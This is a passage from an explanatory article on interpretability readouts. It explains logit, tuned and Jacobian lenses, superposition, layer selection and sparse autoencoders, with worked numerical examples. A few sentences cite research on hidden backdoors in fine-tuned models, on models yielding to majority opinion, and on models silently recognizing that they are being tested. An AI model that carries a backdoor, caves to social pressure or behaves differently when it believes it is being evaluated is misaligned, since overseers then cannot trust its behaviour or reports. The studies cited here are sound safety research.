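# Reading the small set of concepts active inside a language model

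## What it means to read concepts from a forward pass

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. One run from text to scores is called a forward pass. During a forward pass, the network performs many arithmetic operations on long lists of numbers, but nothing in the network labels what those numbers represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, try to work this out afterwards. One of their aims is to translate a model's internal state at a chosen moment into words for the concepts it carries, and this translation is called a readout.

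Much of the current interest in readouts dates from July 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that turns an internal state into a ranked list of vocabulary words. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns this method picks out represent a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, but multi-step reasoning drops to near zero when researchers delete them.

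"Concept" is defined fairly loosely here. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognizable across contexts. "Dog" and "the colour red" qualify, but so do units that people have no word for, which a readout made of words will represent badly or miss.

### One prompt from start to finish

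In one example from the Anthropic paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". This seems to take two steps, identifying the animal from the description and then recalling how many legs it has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The model first splits the text into tokens, eleven of them if each word here is a single token, and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. A stack of layers then works on it. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately and often does the work of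 factual recall. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so the residual stream after layer ℓ is a running sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and a_k and m_k are what the attention part and the MLP of layer k add. An activation is the value of this sum at one layer and one position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer cancels it.

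After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position, the one above "is", and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and "8" has the highest.

We can rule out most of the 440 activations (forty layers for each of eleven tokens) when looking for "spider". Information in these models moves only forward through the text, so the activations above "The number of legs on the animal" contain nothing about webs. Activations in the lowest layers hold little more than the identity of their own token, and those in the highest layers mostly serve to predict the next token. That leaves the middle layers above "webs" and "is", and perhaps above "spins", where it is already possible to guess the animal.

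Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the unspoken middle entity in questions with the same structure. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the middle entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers copied single activations into a second prompt designed to make the model name and describe an entity, then checked whether the resulting text named Lennon. Across six open models, the text named the middle entity in 41 to 78 percent of cases when the activations came from the end of the inner phrase (the position of "webs" in the spider prompt). In the remaining cases, either the method missed the entity or the model never computed it, and the percentages cannot separate the two. On questions that the forty-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the middle entity first appeared at layer 7.7 and the final answer appeared at the last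 token at layer 16.9, on average. The Jacobian lens likewise shows "spider" at intermediate layers in Sonnet 4.5.

### Concepts as directions

If the activation above "webs" does hold "spider", no single number in it will represent the concept, so researchers look for a direction instead. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. The classic evidence for directions comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes every feature of the input as having its own direction, and an activation as the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

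To measure how strongly a concept is present, one takes the inner product of its direction with the activation, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the direction for "spider" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "leg" is (0.8, −0.6). Both have length one, and they are at right angles. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 2 of "leg" is then (4.6, 2.8). Neither entry alone gives the strength of a concept, but the inner products recover both strengths exactly. The inner product with "spider" is 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 5, and with "leg" it is 2.

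The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a model represents each concept as a single direction in its activations. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They support it with experiments in which adding a single direction to the activations changes a model's behaviour in the intended way. However, models spread some concepts over curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces, and no single direction can represent these concepts.

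The example is also unrealistic because it has as many dimensions as concepts. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a large model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. One proposed solution is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a very small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

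Because the concepts' directions overlap slightly, each active concept registers faintly on the directions of all the others. We can estimate the size of this interference by treating the directions as random. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical overlap of about 1/√d, and with k concepts active at strength one, the false signal on an inactive concept is about √(k/d). For d = 10,000 and 25 active concepts, that is 0.05, which leaves the real signals easy to pick out. With 10,000 concepts active at once, the false signals would be as large as the real ones, and later layers could no longer separate them. Compressed sensing, a related branch of mathematics, similarly shows that one can often recover a long vector from a much shorter compressed version if most of its entries are zero.

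If a model uses superposition, only a small part of its concepts can be active at any one moment, so we should expect a good readout to give a short list. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis; the usual evidence for it, single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can arise for other reasons. Even if the hypothesis is right, we can't infer from it whether the number of active concepts is ten or a thousand, and many of the active features may only track grammar or position in the line, which nobody would call a thought.

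### Four claims that are easy to run together

When "spider" turns up in a readout, a reader can take any of the following from it.

- The information is in the activation, and a suitable method can decode it.
- The model could say "spider" if the text called for it.
- The model uses "spider" in this computation, on the way to "8".
- The list on which "spider" stands describes how the model reasons.

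Each of these needs its own evidence, and much confusion about readouts comes from finding evidence for one and claiming another.

Decoding is the easiest to establish. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction from labelled activations. One would collect activations from prompts that imply a spider and from prompts that imply other animals, fit the direction that best separates them, and test it on new prompts. However, a probe may do well by memorizing which words occur. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers therefore introduced control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels for words. A probe that learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones has shown little about the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical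 categories that picks up word identity and gets the categories right as a by-product.

Decoding information with a probe does not show that the model could put it into words, because the probe is separate from the model and the model has no access to it. In one condition of the experiments in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739 on trials where the model had given a wrong one. The model might have given the correct value under another prompt, so the result does not show that it was unable to. The Anthropic paper calls a representation verbalizable if the model is poised to put it into words should the occasion arise. This is a weaker condition than being about to say it, but a stronger one than being decodable.

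Decoding is most often a poor guide when the question is whether the model uses a concept. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models on strings of nested brackets, where the model must close each bracket with the right partner. An obvious quantity to track is depth, the number of brackets still open, and a probe on the residual stream predicted it with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task. But when the researchers removed the depth directions from the activations and let the forward pass continue, accuracy on distant bracket pairs did not drop, so the model did not need them. It relied instead on a single link through which attention in the upper layer attends to the most recent unclosed bracket. Blocking that link cut accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking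 a random link.

Further tests in the same paper suggest that the model does use the depth information, because the decoded directions help determine where the attention looks. Those models had only two layers with one attention head each, but the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses also appears at realistic sizes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features from a learned dictionary. Removing the features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own behaviour flipped up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The reverse also happens. In the image models of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), some middle-layer activations influenced the model's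 count of objects although a probe could barely read the count from them. A concept's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Only an intervention can settle whether it does. The Anthropic researchers intervened on "spider" by replacing it with "ant", and the model answered "6".

The claim about reasoning needs still more evidence, because a list of concepts doesn't show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be the steps of an inference or three associations of the word "webs". For two-step questions, treating concepts that appear in lower layers as earlier steps works reasonably well, as the Lennon example suggests. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reading method to questions with up to four steps and found that this order breaks down. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly,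 the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject of the question, at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model recalls many related facts at once and selects among them later. If they are right, it would be a mistake to read the list as a sequence of deductions.

### Readouts and written reasoning

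A readout is different from a chain of thought, which is the reasoning many current models write out before they answer. The model produces a chain of thought token by token, and each token becomes input to the next forward pass. A researcher computes a readout from activations inside a single pass, and the readout never enters the model's input. In the spider example, the model writes "8" without any written reasoning.

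When a model writes down "spider", the word becomes input that every layer can process. A concept that forms in a middle layer without being written down can be used only by the layers that remain, and sometimes there are too few of them. Biran and colleagues tested this on two-part questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each part separately. They copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, and in up to 66 percent of cases at least one placement produced the right answer. A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that shaped the answer, whereas a readout, being an imperfect method, can name a concept that played no part or miss one that did.

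The order of work follows from the four claims. A researcher first chooses a readout, because word lists, learned features and written descriptions each capture different things, and computes it at particular layers and positions. The researcher then counts the active concepts, and the count depends on the readout and on the threshold used to separate signal from interference. The next step is to intervene to test whether the model uses those concepts, and to look for computation that the readout missed. It is reasonable to apply the readout to a model whose reasoning nobody knows in advance only after these steps.

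## Reading an activation in the model's own vocabulary

The unembedding matrix is the part of a model that turns activations into words. The model applies it only to the final activation, but researchers can also apply it to activations from the middle of the model. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) all do this. They differ in what they do to the activation first, which largely determines whether the resulting words describe what the model is working on or what it is about to write.

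### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. ("Logit" is the usual name for a token's score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.) It leaves the activation as it is:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding. The result is the prediction the model would make if the layers after ℓ added nothing.

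The logit lens works better than one might expect because what a middle layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. But the method assumes that the middle layers store "spider" along the same direction that the unembedding uses for the word. It also doesn't account for later layers converting what earlier layers wrote into a different form.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the effect on Gemma-3-4b, an open model from Google with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens gave continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" in the middle layers. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden backdoors, cites earlier findings that the logit lens favours certain tokens whatever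 the input, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on the open models BLOOM and OPT.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues responded to these faults in 2023 with the tuned lens, which trains a correction for every layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

A_ℓ is a matrix and b_ℓ a fixed vector. Training adjusts both until the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

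This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the next token from an early layer, but it is a drawback when looking for intermediate concepts. Suppose an activation contains "spider" but not yet "eight". If similar activations usually lead to the answer "eight", training pushes the map to turn "spider" into "eight", and "spider" drops down the list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of a two-step prompt with the unspoken middle step "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the model's depth onward. "Mars" appeared at some layers, but lower on the list.

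The Anthropic researchers also found that in the first third of the model, the learned A_ℓ was close to the identity matrix, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ. Since b_ℓ is the same for every text, that part of the improvement in predictions didn't depend on the input.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens also applies a matrix to the activation, but the matrix comes from measuring how the model responds to small changes. Adding a tiny amount to entry j of the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes what the remaining layers compute, which slightly shifts the final activation at position t and at later positions. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is the table of these responses. The number in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final activation at position t′ per unit of change in entry j. This is a first-order description, exact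 only in the limit of very small changes.

Because the layers are nonlinear, every prompt and every pair of positions has its own Jacobian. The J-lens uses the average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this reduces to the logit lens.

A two-dimensional example shows what the averaging does. Let the first entry of the final activation be the score of "spider" and the second the score of "leg". In one context the Jacobian is [[1, 2], [0, 1]], and in another it is [[1, −2], [0, 1]]. Adding one unit to the second entry of the middle activation raises "leg" by 1 in both contexts. It also raises "spider" by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in the other. The average is

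½ ([[1, 2], [0, 1]] + [[1, −2], [0, 1]]) = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

Averaging keeps the effect on "leg" but removes the effect on "spider", even though the latter was larger in each context. The average therefore loses real information about each prompt and keeps what the direction tends to do across prompts. The Anthropic researchers did this deliberately, because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it is using the concept at that moment, and they wanted only the general tendency.

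The rows of the matrix W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. In the example, the vector for "spider" is (1, 2) using only the first context, (1, −2) using only the second, and (1, 0) after averaging. Apart from the effect of the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation, so a researcher can check for a single token without ranking the whole vocabulary.

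For the Gemma prompt about the animal that spins webs, *J-Space* reports that the J-lens listed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25 the list shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26. This is only one prompt, chosen as an illustration, but it shows the pattern the J-lens is meant to produce.

### Computing the average

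Automatic differentiation, which developers also use to train networks, computes the Jacobian one row at a time. The steps for one passage of text are as follows.

1. Run a forward pass and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Pick one entry i of the final activation and add up its values over all positions.
3. Run a backward pass, which gives the derivative of this sum with respect to every stored activation. Each position's derivative contains only effects on that position and later ones.
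4. Average the derivatives over positions. For every layer, this gives row i of the passage's matrix.
5. Repeat for every other entry.

Averaging the matrices over many passages gives J_ℓ. This procedure sums over the later positions, whereas Anthropic's published formula averages over them. The two results differ only by a constant factor if all passages have the same length and every pair of positions has equal weight, and the rescaling step removes that factor.

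Fitting the lens takes a lot of computation. If a model's activations have 4,096 entries, each passage needs 4,096 backward passes, and 1,000 passages need about four million, although many can run together. After that, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the method to study uncertainty in models, points out that the matrix is specific to one version of a model but doesn't depend on the task, so each version needs to be fitted only once.

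The Anthropic researchers used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's training data. When they varied the number from 1 to 1,000, about 10 passages were enough to beat both older lenses, and adding more brought modest gains. Using 10 passages instead of 1,000 takes about a hundredth of the compute, which helps anyone with a small budget.

There are several other choices. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the output of the second-to-last layer instead of the last. Including the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists, perhaps because that layer specializes in calibrating the next-token prediction. A small change to an activation can alter both what later positions attend to and the information they receive. One can hold the attention pattern fixed so that only the second effect counts. One can also restrict the average to future tokens, or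 to the present token, which brings the method closer to the logit lens. Because a few passages produce extremely large Jacobians, one can take the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean, or drop the outliers.

None of these variations changed the results much. Using the mean with the second-to-last layer as the target recovered intermediate concepts slightly better. Holding attention fixed could give directions with a larger effect on the output. Leaving out the first few tokens of each passage, or the positions before punctuation, didn't help meaningfully. Reassuringly, the readouts don't depend on one exact method, but all the variants average first-order effects, so they would share any fault in that step.

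### How the three lenses compare

To compare the lenses, the Anthropic researchers assembled six sets of prompts: two-step questions, word associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, poetry, and typos. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known intermediate concept that does not appear in the text and is not the predicted output. The researchers chose one token position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They plotted the share of concepts recovered against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

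The J-lens performed best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so predicting it revealed nothing useful.

On the prompt about Mars, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 percent of the depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". When the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently, both lenses showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers before those. The two lenses differed most on two unusual inputs, a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters,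 where the logit lens produced mostly noise.

The ranking reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's actual next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens is worst through most of the network, behind even the uncorrected logit lens. The Anthropic researchers see this as a point in the J-lens's favour, because it was not designed to predict the output. The directions that predicted the output best revealed less about intermediate steps than other directions did, and had less effect when the researchers intervened on them.

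That argument is sound, but the test has limits. Requiring the concept to differ from the output puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage from the start, which is fair only if the goal is to find intermediate steps. The score also depends solely on whether an expected word appears, so a lens could score well even if the rest of its list were irrelevant. This is a serious problem for someone who doesn't know what to expect. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers, and they have not measured how often this happens. They also find the logit lens very useful in practice and say that it captures much of the same content in the layers where it works. It may well be enough for a quick look at the upper half of a model.

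### Choosing the layers

A J-lens exists for every layer, but not every layer gives a useful list. The Anthropic researchers used several measurements to find the useful range. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and expressed each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth.

At each layer, some words have similar J-lens vectors and others don't. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely this pattern of similarities matches between two layers. It ignores rotations, so two layers can score high even if they use different coordinates. By this measure, the layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block, and a short one at the end.

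Next-token accuracy marks the upper boundary. The top J-lens tokens almost never match the model's prediction in the early layers. Agreement rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps in the last few, where the lens mostly shows the word the model is about to output.

Excess kurtosis helps to find the lower boundary. It measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of scores, and is zero for a bell curve. If 100,000 tokens have bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, changing ten of those scores to 20 raises the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 15. The excess kurtosis of J-lens scores is near zero, like that of random noise, until about a third of the way up the model, where it starts to rise.

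The persistence of the top word from one token position to the next follows a similar pattern. In the early layers, it is no higher than when the positions are shuffled. It is high in the middle band, where a topic persists as the text continues, and falls again near the output. The J-lens vectors also spread out at the same depth as the other changes. In the early layers, they occupy a small part of the available space, so different words share nearly the same few dimensions.

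Together, these measurements point to a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5, from about 38 to 92 percent of the depth, that Anthropic calls the workspace layers. The boundaries are less sharp than these percentages imply. Some models change more gradually, and sampling only 25 layers makes any transition look more abrupt. The researchers also chose the upper boundary after looking at the data. *U-Space* avoids having to locate the boundaries by fixing the layer in advance at two-thirds of the depth, for example layer 40 of 60. In Gemma, the layers where "spiders" led the list, 22 to 24 of 34, are close to that depth.

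It is still unclear why the early layers give poor readouts. They may contain nothing the model could put into words yet, because they are still processing spelling and grammar. Or they may contain such content in a form the J-lens can't read. All the measurements above come from the lens, so they would look much the same in either case.

In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers found a change at the same depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of the starting vectors of two country names and varied the proportions. As the mix changed, the activation in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about 38 percent of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This doesn't show that the earlier layers hold no concepts, because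 a model could hold a blurred concept before settling on a sharp one.

Some evidence points the other way. The answers to Liu and colleagues' four-step questions became readable well within the first third of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, but they may have formed only during the extra processing in the second prompt. The theory of the J-lens gives another reason to suspect the lens.

### When a first-order map misleads

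A Jacobian describes small changes around one activation, whereas the J-lens applies an averaged Jacobian to whole activations, which are not small changes. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask when this is justified. They treat the rest of the network as a function that takes an activation h and returns y, the average final activation at present and later positions. The linear map that predicts y from h with the smallest squared error has the slope

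W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Stein's lemma implies that the average Jacobian equals W* if the activations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. In that case, the J-lens is the best linear prediction, apart from a constant term, of what the model will represent at its output.

If the inputs aren't Gaussian, the average derivative can differ greatly from the slope of the best-fitting line. For a one-dimensional example, let f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h². If h follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average derivative and the slope are both 3. If h is instead always very close to either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, but f(1) = 1 and f(−1) = −1, so the slope is about 1 and the average derivative overstates the effect by a factor of about three.

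Curvature causes a separate error, even when activations are Gaussian. If f(h) = h² and h follows a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 0. A lens built this way would show no effect from h, even though h strongly affects the output.

Yan and colleagues estimated both errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Both shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, since there is less nonlinear computation left to approximate. They think this explains why the J-lens fails in early layers. The result does show that the lens would work poorly there whatever the layers contained, so finding nothing with it doesn't prove that they are empty.

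In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the Gaussian argument because transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few entries that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also point out that an average of Jacobians needn't resemble any of the individual Jacobians. In four open models, they compared the average with individual Jacobians by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and found that the average was distinct from the individual ones.

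### Which directions survive the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues therefore set aside the question of the best fit and ask what kind of direction comes through the averaging with a strong effect. They write the strength of the lens's response to a direction v of length one as a product:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a is the average size of the response at a single later position in a single context. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of this magnitude that remains after averaging the response over later positions. The context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of that remainder left after also averaging over contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1.

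We can apply this to the two earlier Jacobians, with only one output position, so ρ_τ = 1. The direction (0, 1) produces the response (2, 1) in one context and (−2, 1) in the other. Each response has length √5, about 2.24, but their average is (0, 1), with length 1. So a is 2.24, ρ_c is 0.45, and the product is 1. The direction (1, 0) produces (1, 0) in both contexts, so all its factors are 1. The J-lens responds equally to both directions, although (0, 1) has more than twice the effect of (1, 0) in both contexts.

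Averaging over later positions works in the same way. If a direction changes the output by +1, −1, +1 and −1 at the next four tokens, the effects cancel, whereas four changes of +1 average to +1. The J-lens should therefore pick up things that stay constant over a stretch of text, such as its topic, and miss things that change with each word, such as parts of speech. This fits what Anthropic found, though the explanation came after the results were known.

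Ostrow and colleagues also trained very small, two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of possible states. They used their theory to predict in advance how the J-lens would rank the variables. In one experiment, the variables kept their course from one step to the next with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the lens ranked the most persistent one highest, as predicted. In another, the variables had speeds of 0, 2 and 4 per step on a ring of eight states. The lens ranked the slower ones higher in every training run at the first layer and in all but one run at the second.

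The results for context coherence were noisier. The order was again correct, but one variable that should have had no context coherence had a good deal in the trained models. The researchers take this as a sign that transformers may tend to learn representations that don't depend on context. It is hard to know how far any of this carries over to large language models, which have far more variables and no known correct order to check against.

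The same theory suggests building a lens for faster-changing content by multiplying the effect at each later position τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. Setting ω = 0 gives the ordinary J-lens. With ω = π, the weights alternate in sign, so effects that alternate between +1 and −1 reinforce each other and constant effects cancel. In the small models, this let the researchers select variables by how fast they change. It might be a way to read syntax, but nobody has shown this in a large model yet.

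*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to recover effects that depend on context. Its J++-lens sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices using weights that can be negative. In the two-dimensional example, with one context in each cluster and weights of ½ and −½, the result is [[0, 2], [0, 0]], which is the effect on "spider" that the plain average loses.

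Yan and colleagues examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. Most of the total strength comes from a small share of the pairs. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its close neighbours. Others involve a few positions that affect much of the later text or are affected by many earlier positions. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20 percent of pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept was in the top ten. Averaged over Anthropic's six prompt sets, the count rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the strongest 1 percent of pairs, it fell to 16.5.

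A lens using only each position's effect on itself scored 17.1, so on average most of what the lens recovers doesn't depend on effects on later tokens. Two-step questions are an exception. On these, the full lens scored 16.6, a lens without same-position effects scored 16.8, and a lens with only those effects scored 13.3. A higher count can also just mean that a concept stays visible for longer, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished, so it is too early to adopt their filter as standard.

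### Readouts from open models

Anthropic has published the code for the J-lens, so anyone can fit one, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, hosts lenses for several open models. It is less clear whether the readouts from open models are as good as those from Claude. Yan and colleagues ran the six prompt sets on Qwen3-8B and showed that the J-lens finds intermediate concepts there. But they only compared versions of the J-lens with one another, so their results don't show whether it beats the logit lens on that model.

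Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted lenses on 23 open language models from five families, with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters, using 256 passages for most of them. They compared how the J-lens vectors for 1,456 common words were arranged in models from different families, using the same CKA measure that Anthropic applied to layers. Agreement rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87 percent of the depth. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. The bare unembedding vectors, which the logit lens uses, agreed at 0.64.

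If the J-lens vectors were mostly artefacts of the fitting, they would be unlikely to match this well across models trained separately by different companies. In late layers, the Jacobian evidently adds structure that the unembedding alone lacks. At the first layer it lowers the agreement between models, as expected if the lens is unreliable there. However, two models can arrange words similarly even if neither lens identifies the right concept at the right moment.

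Practical details also affect the quality. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give in to a majority opinion, used Neuronpedia's lenses for Qwen and Llama models. The available Gemma lens came from the base model, before it was trained to follow instructions, so the researchers refitted it on the instruction-trained version with 100 passages. They counted an entity as present if the first token of one of its words ranked in the top 100, which is less than a tenth of a percent of the vocabulary. They then subtracted the rate at which unrelated control entities also ranked in the top 100. This control is worth copying because it is easy to find something that seems to fit in a list of 100 words.

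A researcher also has to choose which words count as signs of the concept, and this choice can matter as much as the lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained for research on whether models silently recognize that they are being tested. It used J-lens scores at the start of the model's answer to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. The measure was the probability that a case with the marker scores higher than a case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A readout adopted from Anthropic reached a median of 0.531 across four benchmarks, and an extended word list on the same lens raised the median to 0.717. The longer list reached 0.821 on ordinary user conversations, but on one of the four benchmarks neither version did better than chance.

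## Reading an activation with a learned dictionary of features

A lens starts from the words in the model's vocabulary and measures how strongly each one registers in an activation. To build a learned dictionary, an algorithm first finds directions, called features, that recur across many activations, and researchers then work out what each feature stands for. A dictionary can cover concepts that no single token names, as well as content that the model uses but never puts into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that most of a model's features lie outside the J-space, so there may be a lot of such content.

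### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately on activations from one layer of the model. It computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature in the dictionary. The encoder takes the inner product of each row with the activation h, adds an offset, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The nonzero entries of z are the strengths of the active features. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus an offset vector. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that ĥ is close to h and few entries of z are nonzero.

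The oldest way to keep z sparse is an L1 penalty. Here σ is the ReLU function, which only removes negative values, and training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty proportional to the total strength of the features. A larger λ pushes more features to zero.

The activation (4.6, 2.8) from the earlier example contains 5 units of "spider" along (0.6, 0.8) and 2 units of "leg" along (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the dictionary also contains an unrelated third feature along (−0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses these same three directions with no offsets. The activation's inner products with them are 5, 2 and −0.52. ReLU turns the last one into 0, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. With λ = 1, the loss is 0 + 7 = 7. Lowering both strengths by half a unit, to 4.5 and 1.5, adds only 0.5 to the reconstruction error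 and lowers the penalty by 1, so the loss falls to 6.5. Training therefore settles on strengths that are too low. Barez and colleagues cite this shrinkage as a key reason for using other rules.

Two of these rules are now common. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any value above it unchanged. In the example, TopK with k = 1 keeps "spider" at its full strength of 5 and drops "leg". The reconstruction is then (3, 4), with a squared error of 4, or 14 percent of the activation's squared length of 29. A JumpReLU threshold of 3 on every feature would give the same result.

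With every SAE, a shorter list of features is easier to read but leaves out more of the activation. Researchers control this tradeoff by choosing λ or k, and Barez and colleagues report that values of k from 32 to 150 are common. The number of active features in an SAE readout therefore depends partly on this choice and is not a count of the model's concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give typical figures for a mid-sized dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model whose activations have 2,304 entries. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of entries. With 160 features active per token, about 0.2 percent of the dictionary, the JumpReLU version reproduced 85 percent of the variance in the activations. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU.

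### How a feature gets its label

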